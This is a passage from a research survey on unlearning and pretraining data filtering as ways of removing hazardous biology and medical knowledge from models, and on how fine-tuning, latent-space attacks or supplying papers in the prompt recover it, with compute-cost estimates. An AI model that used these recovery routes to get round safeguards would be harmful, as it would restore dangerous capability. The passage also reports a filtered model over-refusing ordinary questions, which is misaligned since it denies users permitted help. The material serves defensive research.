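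An error in an early version of the birth-year dataset shows how easily the no-teaching premise can fail. A few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and fine-tuning no longer recovered most of the information for two of the three unlearning methods. Accuracy for those two stayed below 35% of the original model's, close to that of the model that had never seen the birth years. With the third method, RMU, most of the information was still recoverable.

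The models had learned the birth years in a short fine-tuning run, whereas facts from pretraining came back after every method. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove, although they had only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, tests that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more effective than it is at removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

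Later work makes it less likely that such recovery comes from the subject matter of the fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared fine-tuning data on the same topic as the unlearned material with data that had only a similar sentence structure. For all three unlearning methods tested, similar structure did more than shared topic to bring back the unlearned answers. Text that shares only sentence patterns with the forgotten answers is unlikely to have taught them, so recovery after training on such text is good evidence of latent knowledge.

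### Equal outputs from different weights

Unlearning often aims to make a model behave exactly like one that never saw the unwanted data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that achieves this has really lost the knowledge in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They used Korean as a stand-in for the dangerous subject. They pretrained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design, which they call the oracle, on only the English.

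The researchers then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle, a method called distillation. On both English and Korean passages, the training adjusted the bilingual model's weights to reduce the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities. By the end, the difference was close to zero, and the bilingual model predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never trained on it. The researchers trained a model with random starting weights the same way, and it also came to match the oracle.

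The three models now gave nearly the same outputs, and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each of them on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates and compared the best result for each model at every stage. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly. The fresh student and the oracle learned it much more slowly, at about the same pace. A second experiment with a larger model showed the same pattern. In that experiment, multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, and addition and subtraction were the ones to keep. Lee and colleagues report learning curves but no savings ratio, though the gap appeared at every learning rate.

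Models with different weights can produce almost the same outputs but respond differently to further training, because training acts on the weights. The bilingual model could match the oracle by learning a change that cancelled the effect of its knowledge of Korean without erasing that knowledge. Fine-tuning on Korean would then only have to reverse the change. The fresh student had no such knowledge to cancel. It processed Korean passages during the imitation, but learned only to copy the predictions of a model that did not know the language.

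No score based on outputs, including a harmful-output rate, could have distinguished these models on the passages they were trained to agree on. Fine-tuning could, because Lee and colleagues had a never-exposed control for comparison. The models' outputs may still have differed slightly, since the imitation was close but not perfect. Those differences would not explain why the fresh student, which was not designed to imitate any more closely, learned as slowly as the oracle.

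To make unlearning last, Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then trained a fresh student model to imitate its outputs. The student relearned the unwanted subject much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. In a version that needed less compute, they partly overwrote the unlearned model's weights with random noise before the imitation training. At its strongest, this version matched perfect filtering on their small models with 60–80% of the compute. When they applied it to an existing model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed the relearning of WMDP material but also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average.

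### Why filtered models are harder to judge

All these experiments started with models that had learned the unwanted material. A filtered model has supposedly never been trained on it, so it is itself the never-exposed control. The savings ratio then divides the amount of fine-tuning the model needs to recover by that same amount, which gives 1 whatever its weights contain. If the model recovers quickly, the ratio cannot show why.

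The model may have learned the facts from documents that the filter missed, or it may infer them from permitted text, as in the reservoir example. Or it may know nothing about the subject but learn quickly. A model that has read millions of scientific papers understands their vocabulary and the kinds of claims they contain, and may need very little text to learn another specialty.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a pretraining corpus and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on the rest. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of biomedical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A text that short cannot contain much of the medicine in the removed documents. Some of the recovery probably came from learning how biomedical papers are written, and some may have come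 from medicine the model had learned elsewhere. Glarou and Jaggi note that a model can learn about the target subject even when developers choose the data carefully.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting Deeb and Roger's design. They would fine-tune the filtered model on part of the removed subject and then test it on three kinds of material:

| Reason for fast recovery | Arbitrary facts absent from the fine-tuning data | Facts that follow from permitted text | Invented facts taught in fine-tuning |
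|---|---|---|---|
| The filter missed documents | Some return | Some return | Slower to learn than the real facts |
| The model infers the answers | Do not return | Return | Slower to learn than the real facts |
| The model learns quickly | Do not return | Do not return | As fast to learn as the real facts |

Arbitrary facts, such as catalogue numbers or the dates of particular experiments, cannot be deduced, so a model that gets them right after training on other facts must have seen them in pretraining. The invented facts would describe something like a made-up virus, in the same style and at the same difficulty as the real ones. No pretraining document could have contained them, so they show how fast the model learns facts it has never seen. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data should take the same tests, because we would learn nothing about the filter from questions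 that it also fails.

The real pattern would probably be a mixture. The researchers could check for missed documents by searching the filtered corpus for the facts that returned. They could also plant 1, 10 or 100 documents about the made-up virus in the pretraining data of several small models, and measure how many are needed for fine-tuning on some of the planted facts to bring back others. This would indicate how many documents a filter can miss before fine-tuning can recover the knowledge, although a larger model might need fewer.

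Another approach measures how much information the fine-tuning adds, and it needs no control. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure called the excess description length (EDL). It adds up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, just before training on it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

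EDL = Σ [ℓᵢ − L]

ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training answer before it has trained on that answer, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Both are in bits. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on 100 four-option questions, and it ends with a loss of 0.1 bits on new ones. If the model already knew the subject and only had to learn how to give its answers, it might guess on the first five questions and then answer the rest at 0.1 bits each, for an EDL of 5 × (2 − 0.1) = 9.5 bits. If it had to learn the skill itself, with its loss falling steadily from 2 bits to 0.1, the EDL would be about 95 bits. A model that memorised 100 unrelated facts would have an EDL near zero, since none of them would help it with new questions.

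A low EDL together with a large improvement on new questions therefore suggests latent knowledge. But Donoway and colleagues developed the measure with mathematical proofs and simplified models, and one of these models also shows its limits for studying filtering. A single example can sometimes resolve much of the uncertainty about a general rule. A filtered model that understands ordinary biology well might have narrowed the possibilities so far that one paper supplies the missing information. The training would have taught it something new, but the low EDL would make it look as if the knowledge had been there before.

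### When recovery fails

Failed fine-tuning, like failed prompting, gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that this limits their own method. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others, even though they all remained in the weights. Their low recovery of birth years after two unlearning methods is therefore consistent with removal but does not prove it.

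The result of a fine-tuning test can depend on the training settings. Deeb and Roger also tested a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. They tried many combinations of learning rate and training length, and the best one restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning gave the original model. With fewer attempts, they might have reported that RepNoise worked.

The result of a fine-tuning test also depends on the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text was enough to undo circuit breaking, a form of suppression training. A developer who looks for hidden biology knowledge by fine-tuning only on biology text could miss a weakness that ordinary users would expose by accident while fine-tuning for other purposes.

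For the same reason, any measured amount of training needed for recovery is an upper bound on the minimum. The savings ratio divides one such upper bound by another, so it could be too high or too low. In the invented biology example, the control needed 40 million tokens. If a better learning rate would have brought it to 70% after 10 million, the ratio would fall from 20 to 5. If the researchers had instead overlooked a faster way to restore the unlearned model, the true ratio would be higher than 20. They therefore need to search equally hard for the fastest way to train each model.

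A treated model can even be harder to restore than a model that never saw the subject, which makes the savings ratio less than 1. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture with generators retrained without it. After 50 steps of relearning, the unlearned models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, produced fewer of the forgotten pictures than the retrained control. With the same approach to unlearning on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model produced more than the control.

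Glarou and Jaggi deliberately produced a much larger effect. While pretraining on the filtered corpus, they regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed about 2.09 million tokens of biomedical papers to match the unfiltered model, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. This is a savings ratio of about 0.05 relative to the filtered model. Applying RMU after filtering raised the number of tokens needed by only about half. The interruptions may have removed medical knowledge that the filter had missed, or they may have left the weights in a state from which medicine is hard to learn. The number of tokens needed is consistent with both explanations.

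## Removing biothreat text: the Deep Ignorance experiments

Before O'Brien and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, public experiments on filtering harmful text had used language models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on the same corpus with text about dangerous biology removed. They then attacked the filtered models by trying several ways of giving them the missing knowledge, and ran the same attacks on an unfiltered model that had been trained to suppress that knowledge. The unfiltered model's results show how quickly suppressed knowledge returns in a model of the same design, which makes the filtered models' recovery easier to interpret.

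### Building the models and the filters

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The main pretraining data came from DCLM, a collection of about 410 million English web documents. Half of the annealing tokens came from more web pages, and the rest were mostly academic papers, Wikipedia articles and instructions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than is usual at this stage because, if the unfiltered model knew hardly any biology, filtering might have had little visible effect. Each run took about five days on 128 GPUs. The models had the same design and training settings, so any large difference between their scores almost certainly comes from the data. Small differences could be due to chance, since the team trained only one model on each version of the corpus.

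O'Brien and colleagues built the filter's blocklist from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP test had selected as relevant to biological threats. They had a large language model extract from about 15,000 of them technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then kept 6,178 terms that appeared disproportionately often in these papers. The blocklist includes the names of many viruses, but also broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

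The strong filter removes every document that contains at least two blocklist terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but adds a second check for the annealing data. A fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small language model for classifying text, scores the flagged documents, and the filter keeps those scored as harmless. This lowered the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96%. The researchers trained the classifier partly on papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, because dangerous facts on the web also appear outside scientific papers.

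Filtering the whole corpus with both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. Most documents contain too few of the listed terms to need the classifier, and the keyword search takes little computation and can run on ordinary processors.

In tests, the blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents, while 42% to 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The 98% figure doesn't account for web pages that explain something dangerous in everyday language without using any of the listed terms. Most of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or rewrites of them, and the researchers took the web pages from those the blocklist had already flagged. Nobody knows how many of the uncounted pages remained in the filtered corpus.

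### A test that models can partly guess

O'Brien and colleagues measured biothreat knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as virology, the use of viruses to deliver genes, and the history of biological weapons. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but harmless in itself. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could help anyone make a weapon, which would also require practical laboratory knowledge and planning. Because the questions cover only harmless knowledge, the researchers could publish their models and results fairly openly.

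The test has a serious flaw, because someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, whereas random guessing would give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three large language models the four options without the question, and the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. A filtered model could therefore score 45% without any knowledge of the subject.

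The researchers made two repaired versions. For the robust multiple-choice version, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, leaving 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

The other version uses cloze scoring. The model receives only the question, and a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately as a continuation, adjusted for length. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

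Models can still guess some answers on the robust version. The researchers removed a question only if all three models had guessed it correctly, so the remaining set still includes some questions that each model had guessed. Their published figures imply that the three models would score roughly 27%, 29% and 34% on this set without seeing the question text. A score in the low thirties is therefore weak evidence of biological knowledge, even though it is above the 25% expected by chance.

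Cloze scoring, by contrast, can underestimate a model's knowledge, because the model may assign a low probability to the exact wording of the right answer, especially if it is long or oddly phrased. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size that was trained on far more data, scores 65% on the robust version but only 46% under cloze scoring. A cloze score near 25% is therefore consistent with either no knowledge or some knowledge that the method fails to detect.

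### Scores before tampering

The table gives the scores of the unfiltered model and the two main filtered ones. The last column shows the average score on MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
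| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Under cloze scoring, both filtered models score at chance level, within the margin of error for a test of this size. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they keep about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues summarised these results as a fall to nearly random chance, which is accurate for cloze scoring but overstates the drop on multiple choice.

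The remaining multiple-choice advantage could come from knowledge that the filter missed or from skill at ruling out implausible options. The cloze scores support the second explanation, because cloze questions don't show the model any options to compare. The calculation above also supports it, because one of the three large models would have done about as well as the filtered models without reading the questions. But that model was ten times their size, and smaller models may be worse at guessing from the options alone, so some of the remaining advantage could well be real knowledge.

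The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one but did slightly worse on the multiple-choice questions, though the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. Neither filter clearly harmed performance outside biology. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one reading test, and the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

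A filtered model might also score badly because it is unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests, if the filter removed many exam questions along with the virology. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, which they had first screened with the blocklist. The unfiltered model's robust score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them barely changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's low score.

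The researchers also tried to draw out hidden knowledge by prompting the models with worked questions or with text that a program had optimised to produce correct answers. The filtered models stayed close to chance under cloze scoring, although better prompts might have drawn out more.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Few commercial developers have published comparable measurements. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the idea for the *Deep Ignorance* project, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies have the resources for such studies but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright concerns. The article also quotes OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, which mentions filtering pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular.

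Anthropic's report, which Chen and colleagues published in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, is an exception. At a "medium" model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above random guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose.

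By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage on the full WMDP-Bio test, and their strong filter removed about 46%. These figures don't show which team's filter was better, because the models, the questions and the filters' aims all differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little knowledge to lose, at least by this test's measure. It scored 33.7%, well below what the longest-answer rule achieves on the biology questions.

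Both teams found that a filter can lower scores on a dangerous subject while leaving scores on most other subjects nearly unchanged. But Chen and colleagues left to future work the question of how much of the lost performance fine-tuning or prompting could restore, so we can't tell from their result whether the model lacks some knowledge or only expresses less of it.

### Circuit breaking as a comparison

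O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, the form of suppression training that had best resisted tampering in earlier benchmarks. Circuit breaking starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. The researchers add small sets of trainable weights at six of the model's layers. They train these weights to keep the model's internal activity the same when it processes harmless text, but to point that activity in a direction unrelated to the original when it processes harmful text. Later layers then receive scrambled information and cannot produce the right answer. The original weights remain beneath the added ones, much like the capabilities that Jain and colleagues described as lying under a wrapper.

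A second version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge again and trains the model to scramble its processing under those conditions too.

Before tampering, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower biothreat scores on multiple-choice questions and held up better against worked examples in the prompt. Filtering produced slightly lower scores under cloze scoring and did better on average against the optimised text. These tests alone gave little reason to think that the filtered model lacked the knowledge while the circuit-broken model was suppressing it.

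### Fine-tuning on biothreat papers

For adversarial fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the WMDP papers. Each run went through the 24,453 papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens in about 10,000 training steps. They trained each model this way four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added weights. The longest comparable run they found in earlier research was 3,000 steps, although earlier attacks often needed far fewer steps than they used.

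The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but at the end they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model on both the robust multiple-choice questions and the cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this attack as the post-training methods.

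O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, when the filtered models were still behind on both measures. Full recovery by this method would therefore take more tokens than that. Maiwald and colleagues, however, describe the same result as showing that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. Their estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than 100 dollars is for a run that did not fully reverse it. The misunderstanding may come from the abstract of *Deep Ignorance*, which describes resistance to attacks "on up to 10,000 steps" and could easily be read as saying that resistance failed at that point.

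The two accounts may be closer than they seem if they use different baselines. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved all the models, apparently including the unfiltered one. A filtered model could then reach the unfiltered model's original score and still trail the unfiltered model after both had trained on the papers. The original score may matter more to someone planning misuse, because it is the level of knowledge the filter was supposed to prevent. But they do not claim that the filtered models reached even that score, so their result should not count as a full recovery.

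### What the slow recovery says about the weights

WMDP's questions come from the papers used in this attack, so a quick recovery would have been ambiguous. But the filtered models recovered slowly, which is easier to interpret. A model that already had most of the knowledge in its weights should have caught up easily after training twice on those papers.

The experiment also approximates the comparison behind the savings ratio, using the filtered model in place of one never trained on the subject. The circuit-breaking model needed much less fine-tuning than the filtered models to reach the same ability, which is strong evidence that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in place. The evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out is somewhat weaker, because the filtered corpus still contained some relevant text and the researchers had no model entirely without that knowledge for comparison.

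The slow recovery may be partly due to how much text the filter removed. The unfiltered model had trained on tens of millions of documents that the blocklist flagged. Most of these were probably little help on the test, but many would have repeated and explained facts that appear only once in the WMDP papers. An attacker with 24,453 papers has a much smaller and more concentrated collection.

In the ICLR 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues added an attack that uses some of the removed documents. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had scored as most hazardous. When both attacks used 150 million tokens, these documents raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the WMDP papers did, especially under cloze scoring. With either kind of text, the filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one.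 The researchers take these results as evidence that their main attack was demanding, though they expect that an attacker with all the removed data would do better than one with only this small selection.

Other attacks could be faster. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that a small change to the training schedule made fine-tuning slightly more effective, so the main results may understate how quickly the filtered models can recover. Deeb and Roger's method of training on some facts and testing on others would have tested for latent knowledge more directly, but it would have been hard to use here because WMDP was released without the source paper for each question.

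### Unrelated text and disturbed activity

The result was clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the same way on benign text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of biothreat papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biothreat scores did not change.

General encyclopaedia text is very unlikely to have taught the circuit-breaking model so much specialist virology, so the model must already have contained it. The filtered models could still contain knowledge that this kind of training doesn't reach, but they did not share the weakness that made circuit breaking fail.

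The latent-space attacks disturbed the model's internal activity as it processed each question, without changing its weights. A program searched for one disturbance that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, and the researchers then applied that disturbance during the test. The attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted it better. The attack failed against the filtered models under cloze scoring.

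O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the disturbance taught the models better ways of choosing between options rather than bringing out facts about biology. This explanation seems likelier, because recovered facts would probably have raised cloze scores too. But cloze scoring may be too insensitive to detect a small amount of recovered knowledge.

Another of their experiments gives it some support. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false biology and added the results to the annealing data, hoping to make the knowledge removed by filtering harder to restore. One version contained errors that would look plausible to a layperson. The other mixed each paper's subject with school-level facts about cells until the text was close to nonsense. Training on this false biology made the models improve slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions under adversarial fine-tuning,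 but it often raised the filtered models' scores on other measures.

False statements should not teach a model true ones. The researchers suggest that the documents helped the models guess by making them more familiar with biological language. If so, part of the improvement after fine-tuning on the real papers might also be better guessing, in which case the filtered models regained even less knowledge than their scores suggest. Even after the repairs, knowledge is difficult to measure with this test.

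### Information supplied in the prompt

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. On questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, they scored close to random chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when both were given it. The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model make full use of a passage.

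Circuit breaking did better here. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even with the abstract in the prompt, because the added weights disrupted their processing of anything related to biothreats. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend using the two methods together. The combination also resisted worked examples and latent-space attacks better than either method alone.

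But an attacker can fine-tune the model first and then supply the information. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this combination, probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the supplied passage makes up for whatever the filter kept out. The model can then answer questions about the passage like any other model.

Open-weight developers cannot prevent either step once they have published the model. A company that keeps its weights private can control what the model searches and who uses it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could give vetted scientists access to a model connected to a database of sensitive biology and give everyone else the same model without the database. Here, a filtered model's ability to use information from the prompt is an advantage.

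### Limits and a later reassessment

O'Brien and colleagues tested only text models of one size, without instruction training. Their unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 67% for OLMo-2 7B and 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two open-weight models of similar size. A more capable model might infer more of the missing biology from permitted text, or learn it faster from a few papers. But filtering might also remove more of what such a model would otherwise know. Experiments at one model size cannot show which effect would be larger.

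All the main evidence also comes from four-option multiple-choice questions about facts. A model that reasons at length or uses laboratory software could succeed at a dangerous task without doing especially well on such questions. The researchers acknowledge that the line between dangerous and legitimate biology is hard to draw, and that they avoided the problem by using WMDP-Bio as their target. A developer filtering the training data for a real product would have to decide which medical and agricultural research to give up. The researchers do not expect the method to work for every kind of harm, and they report that it seems insufficient against tendencies such as writing toxic text.

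O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack budget of 10,000 steps is not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable papers to be harder to obtain than computing power. They also distinguish resistance from robustness, and do not expect a filtered model to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited high-quality data.

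In the University of Oxford press release, Casper said the model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities. That claim is stronger than these results support, because the filtered models did improve under fine-tuning.

Other researchers can examine the models. EleutherAI's page for the unfiltered model, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, describes a collection of 18 models, with saved copies from many points in training. One was trained on data that went through a much looser filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. Researchers could compare it with the others to study how much hazardous text a filter can miss before a model learns the subject.

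In a forum post in autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried that his work on the paper had "painted a too rosy picture" of data filtering. He did not withdraw any measurements, and he still held that filtering succeeds at preventing learning. But he thought the paper had concentrated on what filtering can do and should have stressed that it is insufficient for open-weight models. Attackers can still fine-tune such a model on relevant data or put the information in the prompt. He feared that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and he expected even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

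O'Brien also changed his mind about how much a model adds for someone who already has the information. The paper had argued in a footnote that a person with a search tool could use the tool without the model's help. O'Brien wrote that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. He noted that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, a capable model that has never learned virology could considerably help someone who gives it the right papers.

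## What it costs to restore filtered knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the post-training methods, but an attack that costs ten times as much as a very cheap one can still be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues based their figure of less than 100 dollars on the price of computing. They estimated that one run of the 305-million-token attack takes about 10 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU, which costs 50 dollars at 5 dollars an hour.

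This is the compute used for the attack, not for a complete recovery, but it is tiny compared with the roughly 15,000 GPU-hours that each pretraining run took.

The 100-dollar estimate covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume that the attacker already has suitable text, and they add that some people may not know how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues also expected data to be the bigger obstacle, but they used the ready-made collection of WMDP papers, which researchers must register to download. An attacker without this collection would have to find the papers and judge which ones mattered.

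Later experiments measured the full cost of recovering filtered knowledge in smaller models. The results range from a fraction of a cent to about $80, mostly because the researchers defined recovery differently.

### Filtering medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tried to remove knowledge a clinician would use, such as symptoms, treatments and human physiology, while keeping general biology, psychology and public health.

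To filter individual tokens, Rathi and Radford first needed examples of medical ones. They found these using Gemma 2, an open-weight model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into thousands of features. A language model described each feature and picked out the medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels that could process the whole corpus.

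Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a document-level filter would have removed, only half the tokens were medical. Token filtering could therefore remove more medical text and less of everything else. At the same loss on medical text, token-filtered models predicted biology papers better than document-filtered ones.

The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in science and other subjects outside biology did not noticeably drop. After chat training, one of them answered a question about how adults get botulism by listing bullying, peer pressure and social media.

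Rathi and Radford also calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training compute with token removal, and about one-thirtieth with document filtering. These figures reflect how slowly a model learns medicine from a corpus that contains hardly any. They don't measure the compute needed to restore the knowledge, because an attacker would fine-tune the model on medical papers, from which it would learn medicine much faster.

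To measure recovery, they fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, using whichever learning rate reached that point soonest. For comparison, they did the same to models treated with the unlearning method RMU. RMU pushes the activity of one middle layer on unwanted text towards a fixed random direction, and changes only the weights in that layer and the two before it.

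Before fine-tuning, the largest RMU model had about three times the medical loss of the model trained with token removal, but its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps. To match the unfiltered model, document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. A high loss before the attack therefore poorly predicted how long the model would resist. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much larger, tenfold advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with circuit breaking and tested their models with factual questions.

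Token removal did not prevent later safety training. Rathi and Radford trained the chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that a token-filtered model can learn to refuse when a question contains words it has hardly trained on. Consistent with this, small token-filtered models were worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore find it hard to set different rules for different parts of a filtered subject.

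### Restoring viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the dollar cost of restoring filtered knowledge in protein models rather than language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2-type models are trained to predict hidden letters from the ones around them. Researchers can use the model's probabilities to rank mutations by their likely effect on the protein.

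The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of all sequences. A slightly looser filter removed only the viral proteins.

Filtering weakened larger models' ranking of viral mutations more than smaller models'. From the smallest model to the largest, the rankings' agreement with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with the looser filter, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical. If larger filtered models worked out more of the missing biology for themselves, it was not enough to match how much more a large unfiltered model learns from viral data.

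The effect varied widely across virus families, however. In the 3-billion-parameter model with the looser filter, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the lost accuracy in predicting viral sequences. For some other families, the rankings of mutations hardly changed, so an attacker had little to restore.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral proteins. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) to predict viral sequences as well as the unfiltered model. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. This compute costs 47 to 79 dollars on an H100 GPU priced at 4 dollars an hour and running at about a third of its maximum speed. Restoring average performance at ranking mutations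 took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly 16 to 23 dollars.

The recovery seems to have been more than superficial. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored model ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on viral proteins it had not trained on. The filtered model, given the same training, ended 0.063 behind the unfiltered model. The restored models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but that may not matter to someone who only wants the viral capability.

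An attacker could also recover part of the capability without any viral data. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its agreement with measurements of viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same fine-tuning closed only 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements unrelated to the fine-tuning data. The filtered model must have had, or been able to infer, some of the knowledge it needed. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained 0.091 ahead, so the missing viral data still made a difference.

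### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi also filtered medicine out of FineWeb-Edu. In a test, their filter caught 99% of medical documents, though more than half of what it removed was not medical. To train the model against medicine, they used the most medical quarter of the removed text in a procedure known as interleaved gradient ascent:

1. The training program runs 50 ordinary pretraining steps on the filtered text. Each step adjusts the weights to make the correct next tokens more probable.
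2. The program takes one batch of the medical documents and calculates how the weights would have to change to predict them better.
3. It changes the weights in the opposite direction, which makes the model predict those documents worse.
4. It goes back to the filtered text for another 50 steps, which help to protect what the model has learned about other subjects.

In their simplest form, the two kinds of step are:

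ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(filtered text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

θ is the model's weights, η the learning rate, L the loss, and ∇L the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The number c sets the strength of the suppression. It was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest, which had 1.03 billion parameters. One suppression step in 50 adds about 2% to the compute.

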